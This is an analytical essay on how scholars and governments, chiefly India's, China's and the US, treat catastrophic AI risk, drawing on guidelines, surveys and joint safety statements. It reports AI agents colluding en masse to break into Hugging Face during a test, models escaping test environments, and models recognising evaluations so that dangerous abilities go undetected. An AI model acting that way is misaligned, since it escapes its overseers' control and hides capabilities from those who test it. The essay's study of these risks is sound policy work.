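The committee came closer to describing what happened in 2026 when it warned that advanced AI systems might create covert protocols or collaborate in ways that cause a "disruptive loss of control". Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) write that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during the test, and that about 700 of them worked together on the break-in over around five days. If the messages were spread evenly over those days, a human supervisor would have had to read one every six seconds. Audit trails, which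 the committee also recommended, would have been more useful than a person at each decision point.

### Why the committee did not want a new law

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It thought existing laws covered many harms. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to deepfakes that impersonate people, for example, and the data protection act applies to training on personal data without consent. Where a law had a gap, the committee preferred to amend it. It said the law against sex-selective abortion needed a review, for instance, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

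The committee feared that heavy rules would burden a young industry. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when all else is equal. Voluntary measures can change quickly, and the committee expected them to produce evidence about which rules should later become binding. *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines* (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025) calls the approach "lightweight".

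These are good reasons for relying on existing law against deepfakes, which usually involve an offender and a victim, but they are weaker for runaway agents. Criminal law generally requires a person who meant to do wrong, and Ravindran and Joshi stress that no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. The Guidelines also favour regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology, so their approach has the same difficulty as the UAE minister's with models that escape during tests.

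Another difficulty is that the committee wanted a risk assessment based on "empirical evidence of harm" and told regulators to prioritise real and present harms. CAICT, the Chinese ministry think tank, ranked loss of control low for a similar reason. The proposed incident database could help, but the Guidelines define an incident in two ways. The main text uses an OECD definition that requires a specific harm, while the glossary also includes unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. If an agent copied itself to a stranger's server and then did nothing, that would count as an incident only under the glossary's definition, which is better for early warning.

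Officials have described the Guidelines as stricter than they are. In a December 2025 release, the government's press office said the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). But the Guidelines are voluntary, so any restriction would have to come from a regulator using its existing powers. The release listed bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency among the risks, but not loss of control.

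### What the advisers say about extinction

In his preface to the Guidelines, Principal Scientific Adviser Ajay Sood called AI a "profound dual-use technology", with risks ranging from deepfakes, misinformation and biased algorithms to national security threats. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at MeitY, wrote in the foreword that the world faced a "critical challenge" because a few global players held most of the computing power, data and models. His colleague Abhishek Singh said at the launch that the government was focused on making AI accessible, affordable and inclusive, according to the Press Information Bureau.

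None of the three mentioned extinction or superintelligence on these occasions. That is weak evidence of what they believe, because they were introducing a policy meant to encourage AI use. The Guidelines' introduction does mention that some experts expect AI to outperform people in scientific research and creative work within a decade, and it raises the question of what that would mean for governance.

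V. Anantha Nageswaran, then India's chief economic adviser, had addressed the risk more directly in August 2023, when he co-wrote a newspaper article on whether AI could exterminate human civilisation. In *Artificial vs human intelligence*, Nageswaran and Tripathi (2023) answered that it would depend on how far people allowed the technology to "enslave" them, which is a concern about passive loss of control. They had written in May that humans would probably outlive the predicted doomsday scenarios.

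Ravindran has said the most. Warrier (2025), in *'TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen'*, quotes him as expecting the hype about superintelligent frontier models to slow down because the models would not live up to it. He was more dismissive in a June 2026 podcast by the think tank Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). According to its AI-generated transcript, he said it was wrong to open a conversation by saying that AI carries "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". Asked for the most overused term in AI safety, he named both "existential risk" and "explainability".

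That percentage is one in a million. He gave no basis for it, so he was probably exaggerating for effect. Still, it is 100,000 times lower than the 10 per cent that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers too low for the next decade. Someone who agreed with Hubinger would find the lower figure a very good way to open the conversation.

In September, after Anthropic staff warned of human extinction, Ravindran made a more substantial argument. *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* (Warrier, 2026) quotes him as saying that there is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination", because a long series of decisions must come before anything happens in the physical world. Eric Xing in Abu Dhabi makes much the same argument. The Hugging Face break-in, which Ravindran had described in print four days earlier, is a problem for both arguments.

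### Is extreme risk a rich-country concern?

Indian writers were making a version of this argument before ChatGPT. Reddy (2017), then an analyst at Carnegie India, wrote that AI would not go "rogue" in the near future and that talk of existential risk must not blind policymakers to real problems such as surveillance. In 2023 India chaired the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an alliance of 29 countries. Its December declaration included the need for "equitable access to resources" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

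Ravindran's case is partly about what a poorer country would give up. He told Singh that existential risk is a fine topic for people who don't rely on AI for basic services. In the Global South (broadly, the developing countries), AI could improve health care, schools and government offices for people who are badly served now. The Guidelines also list harms already happening, such as deepfake pornography aimed at women and recommendation systems that exploit children's attention. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) cites analysts who say India is not yet building the most advanced AI, so wider adoption and its consequences concern it more immediately than a slowdown does.

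The other part of the risk is dependence on foreign models. Ravindran pointed out that two countries control the most capable models and that India has to rely on foreign ones to find flaws in its own software. He would like India to control such models too, or at least to use its large market as leverage over the two countries that do. If Washington restricts a model because it is dangerous, India may lose the tool it needs to defend itself against that model.

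The strength of the first part depends mostly on the probability of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying AI for a year would cause 100,000 deaths in India through worse medical care, but would eliminate a risk of human extinction. India has about 1.4 billion people, so the delay would prevent more Indian deaths than it caused, on average, only if the risk were above 1 in 14,000. India should therefore go ahead if the risk is Ravindran's one in a million, but wait if it is 10 per cent, however poor the country is.

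India could support limits on frontier laboratories and still expand AI in its hospitals, because a pause in training the most powerful models would not stop a rural clinic from using one that already exists. India might, however, have to wait longer for better and cheaper models.

Some Indian scholars think extreme risk matters to India too. Srinivasan Ramani, a computer scientist who has taught at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore, wrote a January 2026 essay whose title calls AI "the surest way to a global catastrophe humanity has so far invented". Ramani (2026) wants a new movement for moral and ethical considerations. *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column in the leading financial newspaper Business Standard, argues that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". Ahimsa is the Indian principle of non-violence.

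A blog from IIIT Hyderabad, another technical institute, takes a middle position. It dismisses a ban or pause on AI research as impractical, but points out that a new drug goes through years of trials, even for use under a doctor's supervision, while companies can release an AI system to millions of people at once with no oversight.

Dependence on foreign models also strengthens the case for taking extreme risk seriously, because a country that runs its public services on them is more exposed if they misbehave and has less power to inspect or correct them. An American laboratory's mistake affected an Indian start-up that used Hugging Face in July 2026, whether or not India considered extreme risk a priority.

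### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The government set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute to test AI systems, draft standards and advise regulators. A central secretariat coordinates the institute's research at partner institutions. Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework* reports that public money funds work on deepfake detection, privacy and cybersecurity at bodies such as the Indian Institutes of Technology. The Guidelines also mention projects on reducing bias, explaining a model's decisions, and "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a model.

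These projects suit the risks that officials name most often. A test of a deepfake detector measures how often the software can tell a fake video from a real one, and a bias test might compare how a model treats identical job applications under names from different castes. Neither tests whether a model would resist shutdown or leave its test environment. The cybersecurity work is more relevant to loss of control, since agents have escaped by exploiting security flaws. The Guidelines list online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition as subjects for the institute's forecasting. They do not list loss of control, although the institute's general duty to analyse emerging risks could include it.

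A network of universities is cheap and can draw on many languages and specialities, but academics can't compel foreign companies to share unreleased models. Computing power is less of an obstacle. By August 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, which includes the institute, was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates. Researchers could use some of them to test whether open-weight models disobey instructions. The committee asked only for "adequate resources" for the institute itself.

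### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the latest in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Ravindran chaired its working group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Only governments and international organisations took part, and he recalls no disagreement about substance.

The group produced the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests and good practices for countries with little data or computing power, and a guidance note on AI governance. India will host the Commons, but governments did not provide enough money for it to develop its own tests. The note, which 22 countries endorsed, lists the issues a national policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. Ravindran said that almost none of the note's supporters would have endorsed a prescriptive text.

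Leading AI companies also voluntarily committed to consider the Global South and to publish figures on how people use their systems, though two declined to sign. A labour ministry could use these figures to see which jobs are changing, but not to find out whether a model had escaped during a test.

Ravindran rejects the criticism that India sidelined safety. He estimates that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That figure can't settle the dispute, because it counts access and safety together, and critics complained that access had displaced safety. He also counts job losses as a safety issue. The summit was largely about safety by his definition, but probably not by the narrower one that prevailed at the first summit.

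The risk of human extinction still came up in New Delhi. Courthouse News reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said there that he believed the head of every major AI company wanted to "disarm", but that investors would fire anyone who did so alone.

### After the summer of 2026

By June, Ravindran thought the risks had changed. AI systems had begun to find and exploit software flaws on their own, which he called alarming if India was complacent. He expected a "new equilibrium" in which developers routinely use AI to check their code. He still wanted more attention to people's emotional dependence on chatbots, and argued that there are enough researchers to study both that and existential risk.

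Ravindran went further in his September article with Jayat Joshi. They blamed the Hugging Face break-in partly on the money laboratories had raised from investors on the promise of AGI, and asked why a company was running such a powerful swarm of agents in a "vessel insufficient to contain it". They called for independent checks, tiered rules on access to models, and mandatory incident reporting. Ten months earlier, Ravindran's committee had wanted to encourage companies to report incidents without fear of penalties. He and Joshi also wrote that India still lacked experts whose daily job is to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems, work that is much of the Safety Institute's purpose.

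Ravindran was still sceptical about extinction that month, unlike the people he had criticised in June, but he had come to treat loss of control as a present problem that justifies compulsory measures.

The government may be moving in the same direction. In *India's AI Reckoning*, Jain and Tiwari (2026) wrote in August that it was finally accepting the need for regulation, having lost confidence in industry because of American restrictions on advanced models and UN findings on safety standards. They want a law that focuses on workers and geopolitical resilience, so even a comprehensive law might barely cover runaway agents.

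On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry explained the delay by citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Officials may be rewriting the paper to deal with more dangerous models, or they may just be late. In 2025 the committee cited the "current assessment of risks" when it rejected a new law, so the ministry has a reason to reconsider if it now says the models have changed.

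## Do surveys and systematic comparisons confirm these national differences?

Surveys and document comparisons have not confirmed that scholars who advise governments describe catastrophic AI risk differently by country. Researchers have surveyed thousands of AI scientists and about a thousand students in Beijing, but none of the surveys below reports state advisers' answers by country. In the best regional figures, researchers who graduated in Asia unexpectedly gave a higher probability of human extinction than those who graduated in North America or Europe.

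### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, each expert sees the others' answers and reasons, without names, and can then change their own answers. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's answers from having more weight than anyone else's, and the repeated rounds let people who misread a question correct themselves.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, including "catastrophic", according to how likely they thought each level was within five years.

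On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions. It gave 21.5 per cent to AI with dangerous capabilities, which include deception and self-proliferation, and about 17 per cent to AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the category closest to loss of control. The estimate for conflicting goals fell to 9 per cent with cost-effective precautions.

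An event counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a less tangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The threshold was far below extinction, since 1 million people are about 1 in 8,000 of the world's population, and $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause that much damage every year.

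Estimates are much lower when the threshold for a catastrophe is higher. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe had to kill more than 800 million people, or a tenth of humanity. Estimates of its probability by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Part of the gap probably comes from who answered, since specialists in a danger tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

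The study reports opinions only for the panel as a whole, so it can't show whether Chinese and American experts disagreed. Even if it had reported them by region, the groups would have been too small to compare reliably. Of the 211 experts whose region the researchers list, 91 were from North America, 76 from Europe, 17 from Asia and 6 from the Middle East. A percentage based on a random sample of 17 people has a margin of error of about 24 points, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers invited people they had identified, asked them to suggest colleagues, and let others nominate themselves. Only 12 panel members worked for a government.

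The panel also includes people who already shape this debate. Many of the experts are listed as co-authors, and three of the co-authors work at Concordia AI, whose newsletters are a main source of English-language reports on Chinese warnings. If all three took part and were counted as Asian, they made up more than a sixth of the Asian group. Another co-author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the EU's scientific panel.

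The severity scores are more useful for comparing what governments emphasise. American institutions write mostly about weapons and hacking, the UAE's AI minister about concentrated power, and some Chinese analysts about rivalry between states. The panel gave weapons and cyberattacks 3.49 out of 5, competitive races 3.49, and concentrated power 3.47, so a government could find about equal support among these experts for calling any of the three its main concern.

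### AI researchers by region

Larger surveys allow some comparison between regions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded, though each answered only some of the questions. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent among researchers who had graduated in Asia and 5 per cent among those from North American or European universities. The median was also 5 per cent both for researchers working in universities and for those working in companies.

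The regional gap may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 52 people out of 100 answer 5 per cent or less and the other 48 answer 10 per cent or more, the median is 5 per cent. If just three people then change their answer from 5 to 10 per cent, the median doubles.

Where someone studied is also a poor guide to where they work now. An earlier survey in the same series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used undergraduate institution as a proxy for country of origin, so a Tsinghua graduate at an American company would count as Chinese. Many of its Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia. The survey found that Asian respondents expected human-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and North Americans in 74.

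In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty, and they note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey series. Grace and colleagues had tried to limit one source of bias, people taking part just because they cared about the subject, by describing the survey only vaguely in their invitations and offering a reward.

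In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent of the 3,718 answers. Another 4 per cent were about alignment and control, and only 3.4 per cent were about existential risk.

This result is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5 per cent, because the result is a share of researchers, while the median is the probability a typical researcher assigns to extinction. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening.

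O'Donovan and colleagues compare universities, companies and the public sector, but they do not report how many researchers in each country named existential risk. About 300 respondents worked in China and perhaps 130 in India, so at the overall rate only about ten people in China and four in India would have named it. The questionnaire was only in English, and the team recruited people who had published papers in English, which could leave out scholars who write mainly in Chinese for officials at home.

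Beliefs about the technology may matter more than nationality. In the same survey, 5 per cent of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the risk may make people worry, or people who find it implausible may not read about it.

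Differences in how well researchers know the safety literature could look like differences between countries. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60 per cent of researchers who know the literature are worried, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. If half the researchers in the first country know it, 40 per cent of all researchers there will be worried. If only a tenth know it in the second, 24 per cent will be. A survey that recorded nationality but not knowledge of the literature would show a 16-point gap, even though researchers with the same knowledge were equally likely to be worried in both countries.

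### Surveys in China

Zeng Yi, who has since warned publicly of extinction from AI, surveyed Chinese people about existential risk before ChatGPT was released. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid responses from AI scholars, developers and people in other fields, collected from May to July 2021, partly by sharing the questionnaire on the messaging service WeChat. About 68 per cent said that strong AI, meaning AI at or above the human level, would pose an existential risk, and 77 per cent said that people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent held both views.

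The respondents closest to state advisers were 63 people with honours from bodies such as the China Computer Federation and the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI. Of these, 72 per cent saw an existential risk and 79 per cent wanted strong AI developed. They are probably more likely than most scholars to advise officials, but an honour isn't an advisory post. The margin of error for a group this small is about 11 points, so the 4-point difference from the whole sample could easily be chance. The question was also only whether there was a risk, so a respondent who said yes could have thought disaster almost certain or barely possible.

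Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese scholars might expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts did. The older international survey found the opposite, with a median forecast of 28 years among respondents from China and 76 among those from the United States. The two surveys recruited different groups in different ways, and neither used a random sample of Chinese AI scholars.

The other Chinese survey, described in Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024, about half from each. Of these students, 17 per cent agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and 64 per cent disagreed. When asked to rank possible causes of human extinction, the students put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

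American adults had also ranked AI last when pollsters asked them a nearly identical question, so the ranking is not evidence of a national difference. Support for slowing down did differ, with about 35 per cent of the students supporting a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, compared with 51 to 61 per cent of Americans in earlier polls. But the students were younger and better educated than the American public, and they answered about a year after the open letter that proposed the pause, when it was no longer in the news.

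If the samples were random, the 95 per cent margin of error for a result near 50 per cent at one university would be 1.96 × √(0.25/510), or about 4 points. For the difference between the two universities, it would be 1.96 × √(0.25/510 + 0.25/518), or about 6 points. If 50 per cent of students at one university and 45 per cent at the other gave the same answer, the gap could therefore be due to chance.

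The samples were not random, however. The researchers recruited on online forums open only to each university's students and paid participants $0.42 to $2.80. Students who use these forums and answer questions about AI for that money may differ from other students, and the formula does not account for this.

Even a perfectly representative sample of students would be weak evidence of what state advisers think. Students don't hold government posts or see internal reports, and most will never advise a minister. Those who do will be decades older, and officials will have chosen them. The poll is better evidence of what educated young Chinese people thought in early 2024, before AI agents had broken out of test environments.

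The surveys' results look contradictory until one compares the questions.

| Who answered | When | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,032 people in China, 29% of them AI scholars or developers | May–July 2021 | Does strong AI pose an existential risk? | 68% said yes |
| AI authors worldwide | October 2023 | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median 10% (graduated in Asia), 5% (North America and Europe) |
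| 1,028 students at two Beijing universities | April 2024 | Could AI threaten the existence of the human race? | 17% agreed |
| 3,718 AI researchers worldwide | June–July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI risk experts, mostly Western | September–November 2025 | How likely are dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe within five years? | Mean 21.5% |

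The two Chinese surveys differ by 51 points, far more than the regions do in the international survey. Wording probably explains much of the difference between the Chinese results. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, so someone who expected it only after 2120 could still say it would be dangerous. The students were asked about AI in general.

### Comparing documents

Documents have an advantage over surveys because nobody asked the writer about extinction. But the result depends heavily on which documents a researcher chooses.

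In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements about AGI from both countries. For China, they searched for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" and prioritized officials and senior academics who advise them. They found people in both countries who worried about intelligence explosions and AI escaping human control. One was Fang Binxing, who wrote in 2020 that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive". By November 2026 he was giving a similar warning without attributing anything like a self to AI.

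Wasil and Durgin looked for statements acknowledging extreme risk, without trying to be systematic. Their collection is good evidence that such views existed in both countries by 2024, but it cannot show how common they were. Suppose each country has 10,000 AI scholars, and 200 in one and 4,000 in the other have warned of catastrophe. A researcher will easily find ten striking quotations in each, and the two lists will look alike, although the view is twenty times as common in the second country. The same problem affects any comparison that relies on prominent individuals, such as Zeng Yi in Beijing and Eric Xing in Abu Dhabi.

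The two lists also contain different kinds of people. Most of the Chinese statements about danger come from professors and a standards committee. The American list includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who was testifying to the US Senate.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, came closer to measuring these differences. In April 2024 they gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents, read them line by line in the original languages, and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. They rated agreement between the two countries as strong on making AI reliable and transparent to its users, moderate on bias and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy.

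On dangerous capabilities, both countries' documents mentioned chemical and biological weapons. The researchers found some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human control, but the American documents discussed these much more. This supports a national difference in official texts, but the finding is out of date. President Biden's executive order, the main American source, has since been revoked, and China's 2026 framework now gives examples of AI evading human control. The same method could well give the opposite result today.

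The mix of documents is a further problem. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, while 115 of the 241 Chinese ones came from companies. Siddiqui and colleagues were therefore largely comparing the American government with Chinese companies, and the two have different reasons to write about risk. They also excluded think-tank reports, which make up much of what state-affiliated scholars publish, although they kept two draft AI laws by Chinese legal experts.

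Two researchers graded the overlaps separately and discussed disagreements, but the team did not calculate how consistently its members labelled passages. This omission matters when a category is vague. Two people who each apply a label to a random half of the passages will agree about half the time, so 80 per cent agreement is only 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

To estimate how common a view is, a researcher would first have to define the group, such as all AI policy papers by scholars at Chinese state universities in 2026. The researcher would then draw papers at random and count both those that warn of loss of control and those that don't mention it. If 20 of 400 papers contained a warning, the estimate would be 5 per cent, give or take about 2 points.

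### Has any survey isolated state-affiliated scholars?

None of these surveys confirms the national differences among state-affiliated scholars. Zeng and Sun's 63 honoured scholars come closest to a sample of this group, followed by the 12 government employees in the Delphi study, which does not report their answers separately. O'Donovan and colleagues have a public-sector category, but it would miss most state-affiliated scholars, who work at universities. Professors at Tsinghua and Stanford would both tick "university", though Tsinghua belongs to the state and Stanford is private. The category also would not show whether the Stanford professor advises a federal agency, as some might.

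Some state advisers have answered such surveys. Grace and colleagues name Bengio and Balaraman Ravindran, who later led the drafting of India's guidelines, among the participants they thank. But the answers are anonymous, so nobody can tell whether Ravindran gave the same estimate of extinction risk, one in a million, that he later gave in a podcast.

A direct survey would be fairly cheap, because some governments publish their advisers' names. The EU's scientific panel has 60 members and India's drafting committee listed 11, so researchers could ask all of them and avoid sampling error, though some would refuse. They would need to ask everyone the same questions, each in their own language, state the threshold for a catastrophe, and ask about probability separately from priority. China would be the hardest case, because advisers who doubted that the survey was anonymous would have good reason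 to repeat the official line.

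## What have scholars from rival states agreed to say together?

Scholars from China, the United States and other countries have signed texts saying that people could lose control of AI and that this risk needs more research and testing, but they have not agreed on how likely such a loss of control is. Their governments have accepted less. By the end of November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also describe an understanding on military AI that does not appear in China's public record.

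### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its first full edition (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. China nominated Zeng Yi and India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, both researchers. The United States nominated Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, and the EU, Saudi Arabia and the UAE also nominated officials.

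The 2025 edition describes loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario. It reports broad agreement that the AI of the time could not cause it, but disagreement about whether it might happen within several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but wanted governments to pay attention because the harm could be so severe. Someone who considers the idea absurd could accept that passage, because it only describes what experts think.

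The 2026 edition's executive summary no longer calls the scenarios hypothetical. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The summary does not mention that experts disagree about whether the danger will arrive, so a minister who reads only the summary would not learn this.

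The same summary weakens its own reassurance by warning that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has such an ability and that a test finds it 90 per cent of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 1 per cent. If models recognise half of the tests, and those tests find the ability only 20 per cent of the time, the overall detection rate drops to 55 per cent and the chance after a clean result is almost 5 per cent.

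The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it could not cover the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in the summer of 2026. Those incidents do not necessarily contradict its sentence about current systems, because it defines loss of control strictly.

### What changed between the two editions

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, which had separate sections in 2025, no longer do. Those two subjects matter a great deal to governments that buy their AI from abroad. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to the 2026 edition to ask for fair access to computing power and data. Neither he nor the British minister who wrote the foreword before his mentioned loss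 of control.

Although the 2026 edition has a narrower scope, it covers loss of control in about eight pages, down from about ten in the longer 2025 edition. But it also has a section on human autonomy, which covers people who trust a system's output without checking it, a problem close to the passive version of loss of control.

The United States is not on the list of countries that nominated panel members in 2026, although American scholars at Stanford, Princeton and MIT helped write the report. The lack of an American nominee mainly affects what American officials can do with the report. In 2025 the Commerce Department had a nominee on the panel, so its staff could treat the findings as partly their own.

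China's position is almost the reverse, because it still has a government nominee but very few writers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is the only member of the 2026 writing team listed at an organisation based in China, although two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the industry reviewers in 2025, and no Chinese company reviewed the 2026 report. Nobody on the writing team is listed at an institution in India or the Gulf. The report is international mainly because people from many countries commented on it. Most of its writers work in North America and Europe, and scholars in China or India might have framed the problem differently.

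### Singapore and Shanghai

Singapore is a convenient host because it is on good terms with both the United States and China. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of leading American AI companies and professors from Chinese universities. They produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use.

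The participants looked for research that competitors would gain from sharing, such as better ways to detect a model that hides its abilities. If a Chinese laboratory publishes such a method, American laboratories become safer and the Chinese laboratory loses nothing. Other safety research is harder to share, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

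The Singapore text presents loss of control as a subject for research. This commits the signers to very little, since a sceptic can support research in the hope that it will show there is nothing to fear. That explains how people from rival companies and countries could all sign it.

The July 2025 statement from Shanghai is much stronger. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and its signers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. They wrote that AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control, which would pose catastrophic and existential risks, and that no known method could reliably keep advanced AI under control once it surpassed people. They called for developers to provide evidence of safety before deployment, governments to agree on verifiable red lines, and more investment in systems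 that are safe by design.

The stronger wording probably has more to do with who took part than with any new evidence. Suppose five experts put the chance of disaster at 0.0001, 1, 5, 10 and 40 per cent. All five could sign a sentence saying that there is a risk, but two would refuse to sign one saying that the risk is "at least 5 per cent". When everyone has to sign, the text can be no stronger than the least worried person will allow. If only people who already put the risk at 5 per cent or more accept the invitation, they can all sign the stronger sentence without anyone having changed their mind.

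For this reason, the Shanghai statement is weak evidence of what most Chinese or Western scientists believe. It is better evidence that the worry does not depend on nationality, because Yao and Hinton work under very different governments and accepted the same sentence. Yao also signed in his own country, where an embarrassing statement could have harmed him more than a visitor.

### A Chinese conference and a UN panel

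The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-backed organisation, published a joint report on AI safety in November 2025. Zeng Yi led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's scientific panel. They proposed emergency protocols that include halting the deployment of a dangerous system. A second report followed in 2026.

Halting deployment was already close to official Chinese practice. Two months earlier, the standards committee TC260 had told companies to contain AI emergencies by suspending the service where necessary. The report added the idea that scholars from both sides could recommend something similar for extreme risks. The protocol would still not cover a model that nobody has deployed. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no service to suspend.

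| Text | Who chose the participants | Strongest point on loss of control | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 | Governments nominated the advisers; independent experts wrote it | Experts' views range from implausible to likely | No specific policy |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Same arrangement, without a listed US nominee | Current systems cannot cause it but are improving in relevant areas | No specific policy |
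| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | The conference's organisers | Researchers should learn to assess the risk | Shared research |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | The organisers of the dialogues | It would pose catastrophic and existential risks | Evidence of safety, verifiable red lines |
| World Internet Conference report, 2025 | A Chinese-backed conference | Governments need protocols for emergencies | Halting deployment, among other steps |

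In August 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to give this kind of work a more formal basis by creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. The panel includes scientists from China, the United States, the EU, the Gulf and India. Members summarise evidence for governments every year but may not tell them what to do, and their mandate excludes military AI.

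The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American scientists sit on the panel despite their government's vote, which is possible because members do not represent their countries. The United States objects to the UN's role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

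A government that dislikes a finding would find it harder to dismiss as the work of campaigners if it came from the UN panel rather than the Shanghai group, because 117 governments voted for the panel's members. But this also makes the panel slower and probably makes its language milder. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work, so a government that wants to know about both bias and runaway AI may have to consult both the panel and the report.

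### The September talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. On the morning of the main talks in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials had just held a dialogue on AI.

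The talks nonetheless produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no breakthrough but thought working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

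Stan points out that the White House did not define an "incident". Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposal would cover an attack on a power grid, but not clearly an AI agent that escapes and does no damage.

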